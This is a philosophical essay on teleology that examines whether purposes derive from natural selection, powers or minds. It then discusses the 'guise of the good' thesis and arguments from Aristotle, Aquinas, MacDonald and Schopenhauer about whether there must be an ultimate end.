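Koons (1998) finds the same account in Charles Taylor's 1964 work. The account fits the heart. Beating tends to circulate the blood, and hearts beat today because beating circulated our ancestors' blood, which kept them alive to have descendants. Beating also makes a noise that helps doctors, but hearts do not beat because of that. So the heart beats for the sake of circulation, not diagnosis.

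The formula also seems to fit Ana's walk to the bakery. Walking there tends to get her bread, and that is why she does it. But suppose she walks to a different shop because a neighbour has wrongly told her that it sells bread. Walking there does not tend to get her bread, yet she still goes there for bread. *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) similarly argues that intentional human actions do not occur because of their consequences in the way that Wright claimed, and that he cannot account for behaviour directed at impossible goals. Appealing to Ana's beliefs would again account for her mistake, but the definition would then be causalist and no longer apply to hearts.

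Ruth Millikan's theory better explains how a thing can have a purpose it fails to achieve. Roughly, a thing's "proper function" is whatever its ancestors did that explains why things of its kind went on being copied. Most sperm never reach an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their proper function, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are sperm now. On Millikan's view, the proper function of a desire is to help bring about what it is a desire for, because desires that did so helped our ancestors to survive.

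Ana may want something that none of her ancestors wanted. Millikan compares this to a chameleon sitting on a surface of a new colour. Its skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern has the function of matching that surface because the mechanism that produced it has the general function of matching skin to surroundings. Similarly, a general capacity for forming desires could give a function to a new desire, perhaps even to Hobbes's desire to square the circle. On this theory, human purposes depend on functions in nature, but those functions consist only in a history of copying that involved no foresight.

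### Whose purposes are they?

One objection is that natural selection gives purposes to the wrong thing. If a fox catches a slow hare, selection doesn't improve that hare's legs but leaves fewer hares with legs like them. So the purposes that selection introduces seem to belong to the line of descent, not to any individual hare. But Ana's purpose in walking to the bakery belongs to Ana herself, since we would blame her if she went there to steal.

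In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) argues that theories like Millikan's confuse two kinds of explanation. Selection explains how a population changed over many generations, but not how one person's eyes or thoughts came to work as they do. Rama calls this confusion the "phylogeny fallacy" and cites the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who complained in 1921 that calling a behaviour an instinct only amounts to admitting that we don't know how it developed.

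Millikan's defenders can answer that a coin may be genuine because of where it was minted, even though we can't learn what metal it is made of from that. A heart's function could likewise be a fact about its ancestry. This seems right about hearts, and it lets us call a heart defective if it fails to pump, but it is less convincing about people's ends. A couple who use contraception have an end that goes against what their sexual desires were selected to do. Millikan can say that their desire to avoid pregnancy has a function of its own, but then the end is theirs because of the content of that desire, not because of anything that selection favoured.

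Learning might help, because it selects among the behaviours of a single individual. If a rat presses a lever, gets sugar and so presses more often, the animal that benefits is the one whose behaviour changes, and its own history explains that behaviour.

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, also discusses such a rat, and argues that there is no need to choose between functions and mental states. In his main example, Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates flowers of any kind. According to a "Mentalist", such as Davidson, whether her liking lilies is Ashwin's reason depends on his state of mind. According to a "Teleologist", such as Millikan, it depends on what has to be the case for such a purchase to work as it normally does. On this view, if buying people lilies has succeeded in the past because they liked lilies, then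 Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason, whether or not he thinks about it.

Butterfill thinks each view is right about some actions. People who see the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether they hope to reach it in time or to make the driver notice and wait. Their running is purposive, and there may be a particular reason for it, but they are not aware of that reason as a reason. He calls such actions "information-based but unreflective" and distinguishes them from actions people do partly because they are aware of a reason.

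A rat probably can't think about its reasons, yet it can press a lever purposively. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the rats dislike the pellets by pairing them with illness. When these rats had the lever again, without any pellets, they pressed it less than rats that had not come to dislike the pellets. So the pressing was more than a habit, because it depended on whether the rats still wanted the pellets.

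Butterfill's distinction is persuasive, but it concerns reasons more than ends. His Teleologist starts by assuming that Ashwin *intends* to cheer Sarah up, and uses functions only to determine why buying lilies is a good way to do it. The rat, too, starts out wanting sugar. So even if functions provide the reasons for unreflective actions, it does not follow that they also provide the ends.

### Do functions depend on goals?

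Tugby's survey reverses the order of explanation. Tugby accepts that many functions come from natural selection but denies that all do. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, which probably did not evolve for digging, yet digging now seems to be one of the flippers' functions.

Robert Cummins had proposed a broader theory, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. But the heart also contributes to the body's capacity to make noise. To exclude such cases, Cummins made a part's function depend on which capacity we are trying to explain, so what hearts are for depends partly on our interests.

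Instead, Tugby follows Christopher Boorse, who held that something performs a function when it contributes to a *goal* of the system it belongs to. Digging contributes to the turtle's goal of reproducing. The moon moves the tides, but this is not its function because it does not serve any system's goal. Even a pocketbook that happens to stop a bullet performs a function on that one occasion, since it serves the soldier's goal of staying alive.

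If this is right, functions cannot give living things their goals, because nothing has a function unless there are already goals. This is a fair criticism of the idea that functions come first, though Millikan could reply that her "proper function" was never meant to cover the pocketbook. Tugby needs another source of goals, and finds it in powers.

### The salt in the jar

Salt is soluble, which means that it has the power to dissolve. Many recent philosophers think that such powers are basic features of the world, and some of them think that every power has an end. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

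1. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.
2. We can distinguish its solubility from its other powers only by saying what it is a power to do.
3. So the salt's solubility is directed at dissolving, which may never happen.
4. Thoughts are also directed at things that may never exist.
5. So physical things without minds have the same kind of directedness as thoughts.

George Molnar accepted the conclusion and held that even an electron has "physical intentionality". Edward Feser and David Oderberg, who draw on Aristotle and Aquinas, also think that powers have ends. Feser points out that biologists say a bear's DNA makes it furry and large, but not that it makes the bear a good mascot for a football team, although it does both. He concludes that the DNA is directed only at the first result. This is close to Aquinas's view that fire has a natural inclination to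 heat things.

Oderberg is among the critics who think Molnar went too far in likening powers to thoughts. Ana can think about bread without doing anything to get it, whereas a power is a tendency to bring something about. She can also think of a loaf on the shelf without thinking of it as in any particular spot there. Molnar compared this with an electron whose landing place is a matter of chance. But Ana's thought is indefinite because it leaves out a detail, while the electron will land somewhere definite, though nothing yet determines where.

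A more general reply is that "directed" is only a way of speaking. Saying that solubility points to dissolving may just mean that the salt would dissolve if put in water, and Feser's biologists may mention fur and not mascots only because fur helped bears survive. Power theorists answer that having a power is more than a matter of what would happen under certain conditions. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the instant anything touches it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, even though it isn't live now.

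Martin's example is good evidence that we cannot define powers by simple statements about what would happen. But we can accept that solubility is a basic property without accepting that salt aims at anything, even in a thin sense. "Directed at dissolving" may mean no more than "able to dissolve". If so, ends of this kind are everywhere, but they do not help to explain why Ana acts for one effect of her walk to the bakery and not for others, such as wearing down her shoes, which she also has the power to do.

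Tugby partly avoids this problem by distinguishing ends from goals. An electron's charge has an end, but only a complex system that can compensate for disturbances has a goal. Tugby's account explains failure better than the feedback theory, because something can have a power it never exercises. A thermostat that nobody switches on still has the power to regulate temperature, and Ana still has the power to get bread when the bakery is closed.

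Hobbes's attempt to square the circle is a harder case. Tugby relies on Nick Kroll's account, which says that a process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption. Hobbes could have gone on drawing for ever without squaring the circle, and nobody has the power to do what is impossible. Tugby claims only that powers explain many cases of goal-directedness, and Hobbes's seems not to be one of them.

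### Ends only where there are minds

Hobbes's failed attempt to square the circle is a good argument for his own view that only beings with sense and will have ends. He could have this aim because people can think about things that cannot exist. No organ or power seems able to aim at something impossible.

If only minds have ends, then we read purposes into living things that lack minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* attributes a similar view to Immanuel Kant, who thought that people cannot help understanding living things as if they had purposes, but that these purposes are only apparent and result from the limits of our minds. Biologists could still say that hearts are "for" pumping. Woodford asks whether such language is a projection of human purposes, a useful research device or a description of something real. Someone who thinks that only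 minds have ends can give either of the first two answers.

But defenders of this view have to explain how thoughts come to be about things. If Millikan is right, Ana's desire is about bread partly because of the desire's proper function. Human ends would then depend on natural functions, because without functions there would be no thoughts about ends. Someone could reply that these functions are only histories of copying and should not be called ends. The disagreement is then partly verbal, since both sides accept that nothing in nature had a goal in view before there were minds.

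The dispute is not entirely verbal, as Davidson's Swampman example shows. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of a living man. This "Swampman" has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory none of his states has a proper function, and she accepts that he has no beliefs or desires. Suppose that he walks to the bakery, goes round some roadworks, and tries another shop when he finds the bakery closed. It is hard to believe that he is not looking for bread. Millikan can reply that a theory of real animals need not fit our reactions to a man who will never exist, much as a theory of water need not cover every imaginable clear liquid. But if Swampman has ends, having ends does not depend on a history of selection.

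### The drinks machine and the intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett denies that minds are about things in any special way. He describes an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal disc of the same size puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. Suppose its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, and wants it to accept that coin. The same state now registers Panamanian coins, and accepting a quarter would be a mistake. This is because people use the machine for a different purpose, even though nothing inside it has changed.

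Dennett thinks human beings are like the machine, with natural selection in place of the owner. If our evolution and present circumstances don't settle what one of our states is about, he thinks no deeper fact does. He agrees with Millikan that human purposes derive from natural selection, but he is less confident that selection gives them a single correct description.

To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires. In one of his examples, a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. Anyone who overhears this can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. Someone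 who knew only physics might calculate the same result from the positions of the particles, but would miss the pattern that makes the prediction easy.

So for Dennett purposes are real, but only as patterns in behaviour. He accepts that a thermostat therefore has a very simple sort of belief and desire. One might object that people take the intentional stance *in order to* make predictions, so ends must exist before anyone can take it. He can answer that the predictor's behaviour forms a pattern too, and that patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. But then the stance is only our way of finding purposes, much as Sehon's rules are, and we can still ask what in Ana produces the pattern. A causalist will say her beliefs and desires do.

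### Can anyone deny that people have purposes?

Alex Rosenberg goes much further than Dennett in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011). He thinks that physics fixes all the facts and that Darwin removed purposes from biology, and he sees no reason to make an exception for people. His main argument concerns thoughts:

1. To have a purpose, Ana must have a thought about something, and this thought would have to be a state of her brain.
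2. A brain state cannot be about Paris by resembling it, because no group of neurons looks like Paris.
3. Nor can it be about Paris in the way that a red octagon is about stopping. The octagon needs someone to interpret it, and in the brain the interpreter could only be more neurons, which would already have to be about Paris.
4. So brain states are not about anything, and nobody has purposes.

Millikan's theory offers a way to avoid this problem, because a proper function is neither a resemblance nor an interpretation. Rosenberg replies that selection is not precise enough to determine what a brain state is about. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at any small dark thing that moves. Since the small dark things in their ponds were mostly flies, the history of selection does not seem to settle which of the two a frog's brain state is about. Millikan answers that it is about food, because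 frogs survived by catching food, not dark specks. This is reasonable, but it is less clear that selection could distinguish Oedipus's wish to marry Jocasta from a wish to marry his mother.

The usual objection to Rosenberg is that his view undermines itself. If no thought is about anything, then neither is the thought that no thought is about anything, and he cannot have written his book to convince anyone. Rosenberg expected this objection and replies that his book rearranges its readers' neural circuits, replacing bad information with better information, rather than making statements.

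Another reply adapts an argument that Paul Churchland gave in 1981 in defence of a similar position. Churchland imagined someone who believes that a "vital spirit" keeps living things alive, and who argues that anyone who denies this must be dead and so cannot be saying anything. This argument assumes the theory in dispute. Similarly, Rosenberg's critics assume that his sentences can have meaning only if thoughts are about things in the ordinary way.

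Churchland's reply shows that Rosenberg doesn't contradict himself just by speaking, but it doesn't explain what he would put in place of meaning and truth. Biologists can explain life without appealing to a vital spirit. But Rosenberg has to explain how one reader's neural circuits can contain better information than another's without mentioning what thoughts are about. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in a purely physical sense, but they are not mistaken about it, as Rosenberg thinks people who believe in purposes are mistaken. He could say that these people's circuits produce worse predictions, but a prediction also has to be about something.

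## Must an end seem good, and must there be an ultimate end?

Suppose Rosenberg is wrong and people do have purposes. We can still ask what having a purpose involves. Aristotelians and Thomists usually make two claims about this. One is that whatever people intend or desire seems good to them in some respect (the "guise of the good"). The other is that each person has an ultimate end and wants everything else for its sake. Ana's walk to the bakery easily fits the first claim, because she thinks it would be good to have bread for breakfast. It is much less obvious that she walks there for the sake of an ultimate end.

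### The apparent good

Plato held that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake, and Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, finds versions of the idea in Aristotle, Aquinas, Kant, Anscombe and Davidson. Aquinas derived it from his definition of the will as a rational appetite. In *The Objects of the Will* he argues roughly as follows:

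1. The will is an appetite, and an appetite is an inclination towards something.
2. A thing inclines only towards what resembles it and suits it.
3. Whatever exists is good in so far as it exists.
4. So every inclination is towards something good.
5. The will inclines towards things as the person apprehends them.
6. So whatever someone wills must appear good to them, though it may not be good.

Aquinas considers the objection that eyesight takes in both black and white, so the will should be able to pursue both good and bad. He replies that the will responds to bad things by avoiding them. Another objection is that people also will things that don't exist, such as not speaking. He answers that the mind can treat an absence as if it were a thing, and that Aristotle counted the lack of something bad as a good.

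The argument relies on Aquinas's picture of nature, in which fire, sheep and people all incline to what suits them, so a philosopher who denies natural ends can reject the second step. The last step is also doubtful. A sheep goes towards grass because it perceives the grass and grass suits it. It does not need to perceive the grass *as good*, and a thirsty person might be drawn to water in the same way. Aquinas would answer that people, unlike sheep, can think of good in general, but it does not follow that they must do so whenever they want something.

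In the third part of the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that we judge things to be good because we want them, rather than wanting them because we judge them to be good. If he is right, Ana's bread will always seem good to her while she wants it, but that does not explain why she wants it.

### A saucer of mud

Anscombe defended the guise of the good without relying on a theory of nature. She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything; he just wants it. Anyone who took him seriously, she thought, would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful. Until he says something of this kind, we do not understand what he means by "want".

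She called such an answer a "desirability characterisation". Once someone has given one, there is no point in asking again what they want the thing for. If a Nazi thinks it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews, to use one of her examples, we cannot sensibly ask him what he wants to do the befitting thing *for*, though we can attack his reasoning in other ways. She did not think everyone must give the same answer, because there are many forms of good. However, as *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) points out, she allowed that the person may be wrong to think the thing has the good feature, but held that the feature "must really be one of the many forms of good". A man who wants mud because he believes it cures rheumatism may be mistaken about mud, but he is right that health is a good.

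Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, doubts that the questions stop where Anscombe thought they did. He imagines a man who loves his food, becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable, and orders a nut cutlet "because it's healthy". If we stopped there, we would take the man for a hypochondriac, when he is after pleasure. So "healthy" is sometimes the last answer and sometimes not, and we can't list the last answers in advance.

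Gosling's other example is more damaging. A man on holiday is looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He is surprised to be asked what the good of breakfast is. He may agree that it is enjoyable and keeps one going through the morning, but neither was his reason for wanting it. He just always has breakfast. Anscombe allowed that people do some things for no particular reason, such as standing on tiptoe to see if they can reach a spot on the wall, but this man is working out how to get what he wants. We could count breakfast itself as a form of good, but then we would have to count lunch and tea as well.

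Gosling suggests that the search for breakfast may be a poor example of reasoning, because the man has never considered why he wants breakfast, though he doesn't think this clearly shows a defect in the man. Either way, "to have breakfast" fully explains why the man is looking for a restaurant. All that remains of Anscombe's claim is that people who stop to think can usually find something good about their ends.

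### Wanting things because they are bad

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued against the link between wanting something and seeing it as good. People who are depressed or worn out may see clearly how much good they could do and have no wish to do it. This does not refute the guise of the good, which says only that what people want seems good to them. But Stocker also thought that people who are angry, jealous or humiliated often want to harm someone *because* it is harm.

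Defenders usually reply that the harm seems good in some way, perhaps because the victim deserves it. Anscombe made a similar reply about Satan, who says in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good." If we asked him what is good about evil, he might answer that choosing it keeps his will free and submits him to nobody. David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), objects that this makes Satan a lover of the good who is merely mistaken about where to find it. Velleman thinks people can be more perverse than that. Someone in despair may smash the crockery because doing so is stupid and destructive, and would lose interest if it turned out to be useful.

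Rosalind Hursthouse described a woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph of another woman she hates, without believing that this will hurt her enemy. She would probably refuse to take a calming pill instead, which suggests that she isn't doing it to relieve her feelings. But she does have a purpose, since she is scratching at the photograph to get the eyes out and would fetch scissors if her nails weren't sharp enough.

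Huoranszki offers a different sort of counterexample. He puts salt in his coffee to sweeten it, thinking the salt is sugar. He says that he does this intentionally, although putting salt in coffee does not appear good to him. But he is intentionally trying to sweeten his coffee, and that does seem good to him. He does not intentionally put *salt* in it, just as Oedipus did not intentionally marry his mother. Huoranszki's better objection is that nothing can appear good to a creature that has no appearances. If he is right that a spider spins its web for an end without representing that end, then at least some ends do not seem good to anyone.

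### What a desire adds

Velleman also argues that desiring something does not include judging it to be good. Suppose Ana wants bread. If "good" is part of what she thinks, she needs the concept of good to want anything, and toddlers who lack the concept could not want biscuits. If "good" instead describes the *way* she thinks of having bread, it seems to mean only that she treats having bread as something to bring about, whereas if she believed she had bread, she would treat it as already so. But treating something as to be brought about is just wanting it, not finding it good.

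Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), replies that a desire is more like an appearance than a judgement. A straight stick looks bent in water, even to someone who knows that it is straight. Similarly, a cigarette can look good to a smoker who judges that it would be better not to smoke. The comparison also helps explain how toddlers can want things before they have the concept of good, since a child can see something red before she has the concept of red. But we can say what it is for a stick to look bent without mentioning anyone's wants, and it is harder to do this for a cigarette's looking good. If "it looks good to him" only means that he is drawn to it, Velleman can accept Tenenbaum's claim without changing his own view.

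Warren Quinn, in work published in 1993, describes a man who turns on every radio that he sees is off. The man is disposed to turn radios on, but not in order to hear music or news or to avoid silence. Quinn thought that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn them on. Defenders of the guise of the good conclude that a normal desire must include seeing something good in what one wants.

The example shows that being disposed to do something is not enough to make it look sensible, even to the person doing it. But by the tests that work for Ana's bread, the man still has an end, which is to get the radio on. He would cross the room to reach a radio, and if the switch were broken he might look for another way to turn it on.

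*Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* discusses a principle that connects these points: if someone acts for a reason, the action must be intelligible to them. Its example is a real man called Dave, who could find no reason for what he had done. Defenders of the guise of the good think that an action is intelligible only to someone who sees some good in it. The paper reports Kieran Setiya's objection that seeing an action as good is not enough to make it intelligible. For example, Ana could see that standing on one leg all morning would be good for her balance and still be baffled to find herself doing it.

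Setiya gives his own account of acting for a reason in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). On this account, when Ana walks to the bakery because she is out of bread, she takes that fact to explain why she is walking there. She probably also thinks it counts in favour of going, but Setiya denies that she has to. On his view, the answer to "Why are you doing that?" explains the action rather than justifying it.

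Joseph Raz disagrees. *Beyond 'Rationalism'* (Bridges 2023) quotes him as saying that whatever we choose, we choose for a reason that supports it as we see it. For Raz, a reason for doing something is a fact that shows some value in doing it, so anyone who acts for a reason believes that there is some good in the action. He does not require them to think it the *best* thing to do, and he accepts that some intentional actions, such as kicking a door in frustration, are not done for a reason. Raz can therefore treat the woman with the photograph as an exception, but he then accepts that she acts intentionally, with an end in view, although she sees nothing good in it. His version of the guise of the good is about reasons, and we can explain an action by its end without relying on that thesis.

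Frey (2023) draws on Anscombe's account of practical knowledge to defend a stronger thesis, that knowing what one is doing *is* knowing the supposed good of doing it, because people who act intentionally are consciously carrying out a rational order of means and ends. This fits the man at the pump better than Gosling's holidaymaker, who knows that he is looking for a restaurant and why, but has never thought about the good of breakfast. Joint action raises another difficulty. *Anscombe, joint action, and the guise of the good* points out that people seem able to collaborate a lot without any shared idea of the good they are trying to achieve. Two neighbours might carry a piano upstairs together, one for money and the other out of kindness, so that each sees some good in it but they may have no shared idea of what that good is.

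### Odd exercises of a capacity

Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, argues that the guise of the good describes the capacity to act, and is not a generalisation that a single exception would refute. Similarly, it is true that horses have four legs even though some horses have lost one. Fix thinks his reading explains how the supposed counterexamples are possible and why they strike us as odd, since they are exercises of the capacity to act but not typical ones. In *The Error Condition*, he similarly argues that an error is an imperfection of an action. So the despairing man who smashes the crockery has acted, but his action falls short as an action.

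This improves on replies that look for some hidden good in every perverse act. It also accounts for why we want a special explanation when someone turns on radios for no reason but not when someone buys bread, a difference the critics tend to ignore. But it does not fit all the cases, since there is nothing odd about a man on holiday who wants breakfast out of habit.

Fix also needs a reason to think that the capacity to act is a capacity for pursuing what seems good, and not just for getting what one wants. Both descriptions fit most actions, but they differ on the man who turns on radios, since he gets what he wants without seeing anything good in it. We can say that a three-legged horse lacks something because we know how horses live. A capacity that sets a standard for its own exercise is much like a natural end in Aristotle's sense, so people who don't believe in natural ends will ask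 where the standard comes from.

Even if Fix is right, a particular action can have an end that does not seem good to the person acting. "She did it to get the eyes out of the photograph" remains a true explanation of what the woman did, though Fix would add that something had gone wrong.

### Does every road lead to the same place?

The idea of an ultimate end goes back to a sentence near the beginning of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He supposes that we want some end of our actions for itself and everything else for its sake. He also supposes that we don't choose everything for the sake of something further, because then our choices would go on without limit, and desire would be empty and pointless. If both are true, he concludes, this end is clearly the good, and the highest good.

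Many readers have thought that Aristotle was trying to prove that there is such an end. On this reading, he argues that chains of purposes cannot go on for ever, and concludes that they all end in the same thing. Anscombe accused him of moving illegitimately from "all chains must stop somewhere" to "there is somewhere that all chains must stop". In symbols, let S(c, e) mean that chain of purposes c stops at end e. The premise and the conclusion are then:

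- Premise: ∀c ∃e S(c, e). For every chain, there is an end at which it stops.
- Conclusion: ∃e ∀c S(c, e). There is an end at which every chain stops.

The conclusion does not follow, just as it does not follow from everyone's having a mother that someone is everyone's mother. Ana's reasons for buying bread and for playing the piano stop at different points. If she had no other purposes, the premise would be true of her and the conclusion false.

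Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, thinks Aristotle did not commit this fallacy. The sentence begins with "if", so Aristotle is saying what would follow if there were one end for which we want everything else. He gives his grounds for believing in such an end later, when he claims that people want honour, pleasure and understanding both for themselves and for the sake of *eudaimonia*, a fully satisfactory life. This seems the better reading of the sentence, but it makes the case for an ultimate end depend on the later claim, and Finnis admits that Aristotle offers no argument for that claim.

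Finnis finds the missing argument in Aquinas. Whatever good we achieve, we can always ask whether a life with that good in it would be fully satisfactory. No single good is enough for that, so we see each one as part of something more complete. The question always makes sense, but being able to ask it about the piano does not mean that Ana plays for the sake of a satisfactory life. She could also ask whether her playing would please her grandmother, and that would not make pleasing her grandmother her end.

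### Aquinas's arguments for one ultimate end

In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas argues separately that a series of ends must stop, that nobody can have two ultimate ends at once, and that whatever people want, they want for the sake of their ultimate end.

He says that a series of ends must stop in both directions. If there were no last end, nothing would move us to want the things that lead to it. If there were no first step, we would deliberate for ever and never begin. His argument about the last end is fairly persuasive. If Ana wants a bus ticket only to get to work, and wants to get to work only to earn money, her wanting has to come from something she does not want merely as a means. He allows an endless succession of ends that are only accidentally connected, but not an endless series in which Ana wants each thing only for the sake of the next.

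He then gives three reasons why one person cannot have two ultimate ends at the same time:

- Everyone seeks their own completion, so an ultimate end has to leave nothing else to desire. If Ana had two, each would leave out the other.
- Willing has to start from something that people desire by nature, and nature tends to one thing.
- Actions get their kind from their ends. All voluntary actions belong to one wider kind, so they must share an ultimate end.

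These are real arguments, so Aquinas does not simply infer that all chains stop at one place because each stops somewhere. But he changes what he means by an ultimate end. The argument that a series must stop shows only that people want some things for their own sake. The argument from completion concerns an end that satisfies every desire, and nothing so far shows that anyone has such an end. His premise that everyone seeks their own completion is meant to show this, but it is a claim about natural ends. His appeal to nature has the same weakness. Finnis accepts that human nature is a unity but thinks it is complex. Friendship, for example, involves wanting another person's good for that person's sake as well as wanting one's own, so he concludes that an ultimate end must be correspondingly complex.

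Aquinas argues that people want everything for their ultimate end, because any lesser good attracts them as a beginning of the complete one. They do not have to think about this end all the time, just as a traveller does not think about her destination at every step. Games and jokes have no purpose outside themselves, but they are pleasant or restful, and so belong to the person's complete good.

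The comparison with a traveller suggests a test. A traveller who learned that her road did not lead where she was going would take another. So if Ana's ultimate end were wealth, she should give up the piano on learning that it would never make her richer. Most people who care about money would not give up such things, so by this test wealth is not their ultimate end. Aquinas accepts that people place their ultimate end in different things, such as riches or pleasure, just as some people prefer the sweetness of wine and others that of honey. He thinks they all want the same thing only in the sense that they all want their own good to be complete. But an end described this generally passes the test too easily, because whatever Ana cares about, including the piano, will count as part of her complete good.

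### MacDonald's defence

Scott MacDonald (1991), in *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning*, replies to Anscombe on Aquinas's behalf. He makes the two meanings of "ultimate end" explicit. A *weak* ultimate end is something a person wants for itself. A *strong* ultimate end completely satisfies all of a person's rational desires. He then revises four claims that he finds in Aquinas:

| Aquinas's claim | MacDonald's version |
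|---|---|
| Every human action is for an end. | Every action that comes from deliberate willing is for an end. |
| Every human action is for an ultimate end. | Every fully rational action is for at least one weak ultimate end. |
| One person's actions are all for a single ultimate end. | A fully rational person's actions are all for a single strong ultimate end. |
| All people's actions are for the same ultimate end. | Fully rational people all share a strong ultimate end, but only in a formal sense. |

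MacDonald reads these claims as describing what it is to act rationally, not as generalising about what people do. Anscombe had also objected that some actions have no particular end. MacDonald sets those actions aside because they do not come from deliberate willing.

MacDonald argues that a person's many ends can form one strong ultimate end, because such an end can be a collection. A mother can love her children for their own sake and also see loving them as part of living well, because a part of an end is not merely a means to it. Because people can think about good in general as well as particular goods, they can notice that the things they want conflict and work out which of them fit together into the best life. MacDonald thinks a rational person will end up with one such collection, since two would pull them in incompatible directions. He thinks this argument works without Aquinas's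 premise that everything seeks its own perfection. If he is right, someone can believe in an ultimate end without believing in natural ends.

This avoids the fallacy but commits MacDonald to a claim that is hard to believe. His example is Albert Schweitzer, who was drawn to both science and music. MacDonald says that once Schweitzer had chosen science, he could still see music as worth pursuing for itself but no longer desired it. Yet people often go on wanting what they have given up. MacDonald needs the claim because a strong ultimate end is supposed to leave no rational desire unsatisfied. Bratman's distinction between wanting and intending fits the case better. It would be irrational for Schweitzer to *intend* two careers that he knew he could not combine, but not to want both. So MacDonald's argument supports the claim that a rational person has one consistent set of plans, which is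 much weaker than the claim that they have an ultimate end.

MacDonald's version may also no longer be Aquinas's. *A single ultimate end only for "fully rational" agents* (2001) criticises the restriction to fully rational people, and Aquinas himself says that people want *everything* for the sake of their ultimate end. One counterexample in this debate is a politician who lives for both power and sexual pleasure, and wants neither for the sake of the other. MacDonald can say that the politician's ultimate end is a life that contains both. But as *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings* notes, Aquinas concluded that nobody's desire can tend towards two *things* as ultimate ends. He supports this with St Paul's remark about gluttons whose god is their belly, which is a concrete thing rather than an abstract idea of happiness.

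On MacDonald's view, ordinary explanations by ends need no revision. "Ana plays the piano because she enjoys it" is a complete answer to the question of why she plays. We need to mention her ultimate end only when we ask why she spent the evening at the piano rather than with her friend.

### Several ends and no ranking

Perhaps there is no answer to that question. Raz thinks that people usually find several options worth choosing, with none supported by stronger reasons than the others. His opponents think that this would make choices mysterious, because if Ana saw no more reason to play the piano than to visit her friend, her reasons could not explain why she played the piano. Raz concludes that reasons explain only part of what we do, and that the will explains the rest.

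Bridges thinks that both sides ask too much of an explanation. In his example, someone drives downtown to get a haircut. We can ask why she did not take the train, and she may have an answer, but "to get a haircut" was already the reason she went. Bridges says that to give someone's reason is to give the point the action had for them, and we do not have to show that no alternative had as much point. If he is right, one argument for an ultimate end fails, because explanations by ends don't need a common measure to rank the alternatives.

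He also argues that ends need not be results. Someone may resign from a post that she got unfairly because it would be dishonest to stay, although she expects only bad consequences. Her end is to act honestly, and resigning is a way of doing that, not a way of producing it. An end like this would be difficult to compare with a loaf of bread or an evening at the piano.

Finnis also believes in several basic goods, none of which is merely a means to another. But he keeps a last end, integral human fulfilment, which includes them all. He says it is an ideal that guides moral choices, not a goal that anyone can reach in this life. When Ana practises a scale, she is not trying to bring about this ideal, even if it guides her choices. So on Finnis's view, too, her particular ends explain what she does.

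### Schopenhauer's aimless will

Arthur Schopenhauer went further than the defenders of unranked ends. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argued that everything in the world, from falling stones to human beings, is the appearance of a single will that strives without any final aim. A plant grows from seed to flower to fruit, and the fruit contains a seed that starts the process again. People treat each wish as if satisfying it were the final goal of all their willing, but once they have what they wanted, they want something else or get bored.

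He did not deny that people act for ends. He thought that someone can always say why they are doing a particular thing, but that if asked why they want anything at all, they would have no answer and would find the question absurd. So Ana can truthfully say that she is walking to the bakery for bread. Aquinas would add that she also wants a complete good, and that if she did not want that, she would not want the bread.

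Schopenhauer's view differs from the endless series that Aquinas ruled out. In that series, Ana would want each thing only for the sake of the next. In Schopenhauer's account, she gets her bread, eats it, and then wants to play the piano, but she does not want the bread *in order to* want the piano afterwards. Aquinas's argument that a series of ends must stop therefore does not apply to Schopenhauer, who needs only an endless succession of wants, each with its own end.

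To refute Schopenhauer, Aquinas would have to rely on his claim that everyone seeks their own completion. Schopenhauer can grant that people imagine a state in which they would want nothing more, but deny that this is what moves them. He has no good argument, however, that nothing could satisfy them. His evidence is that new desires usually follow old ones, but we would expect that of creatures with recurring needs such as hunger, whether or not some of them are happy.

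Schopenhauer also held that there is will in stones and plants, but few philosophers have accepted this. If he was wrong, the succession of human wants he described needs some other cause, but it does not need an ultimate end.
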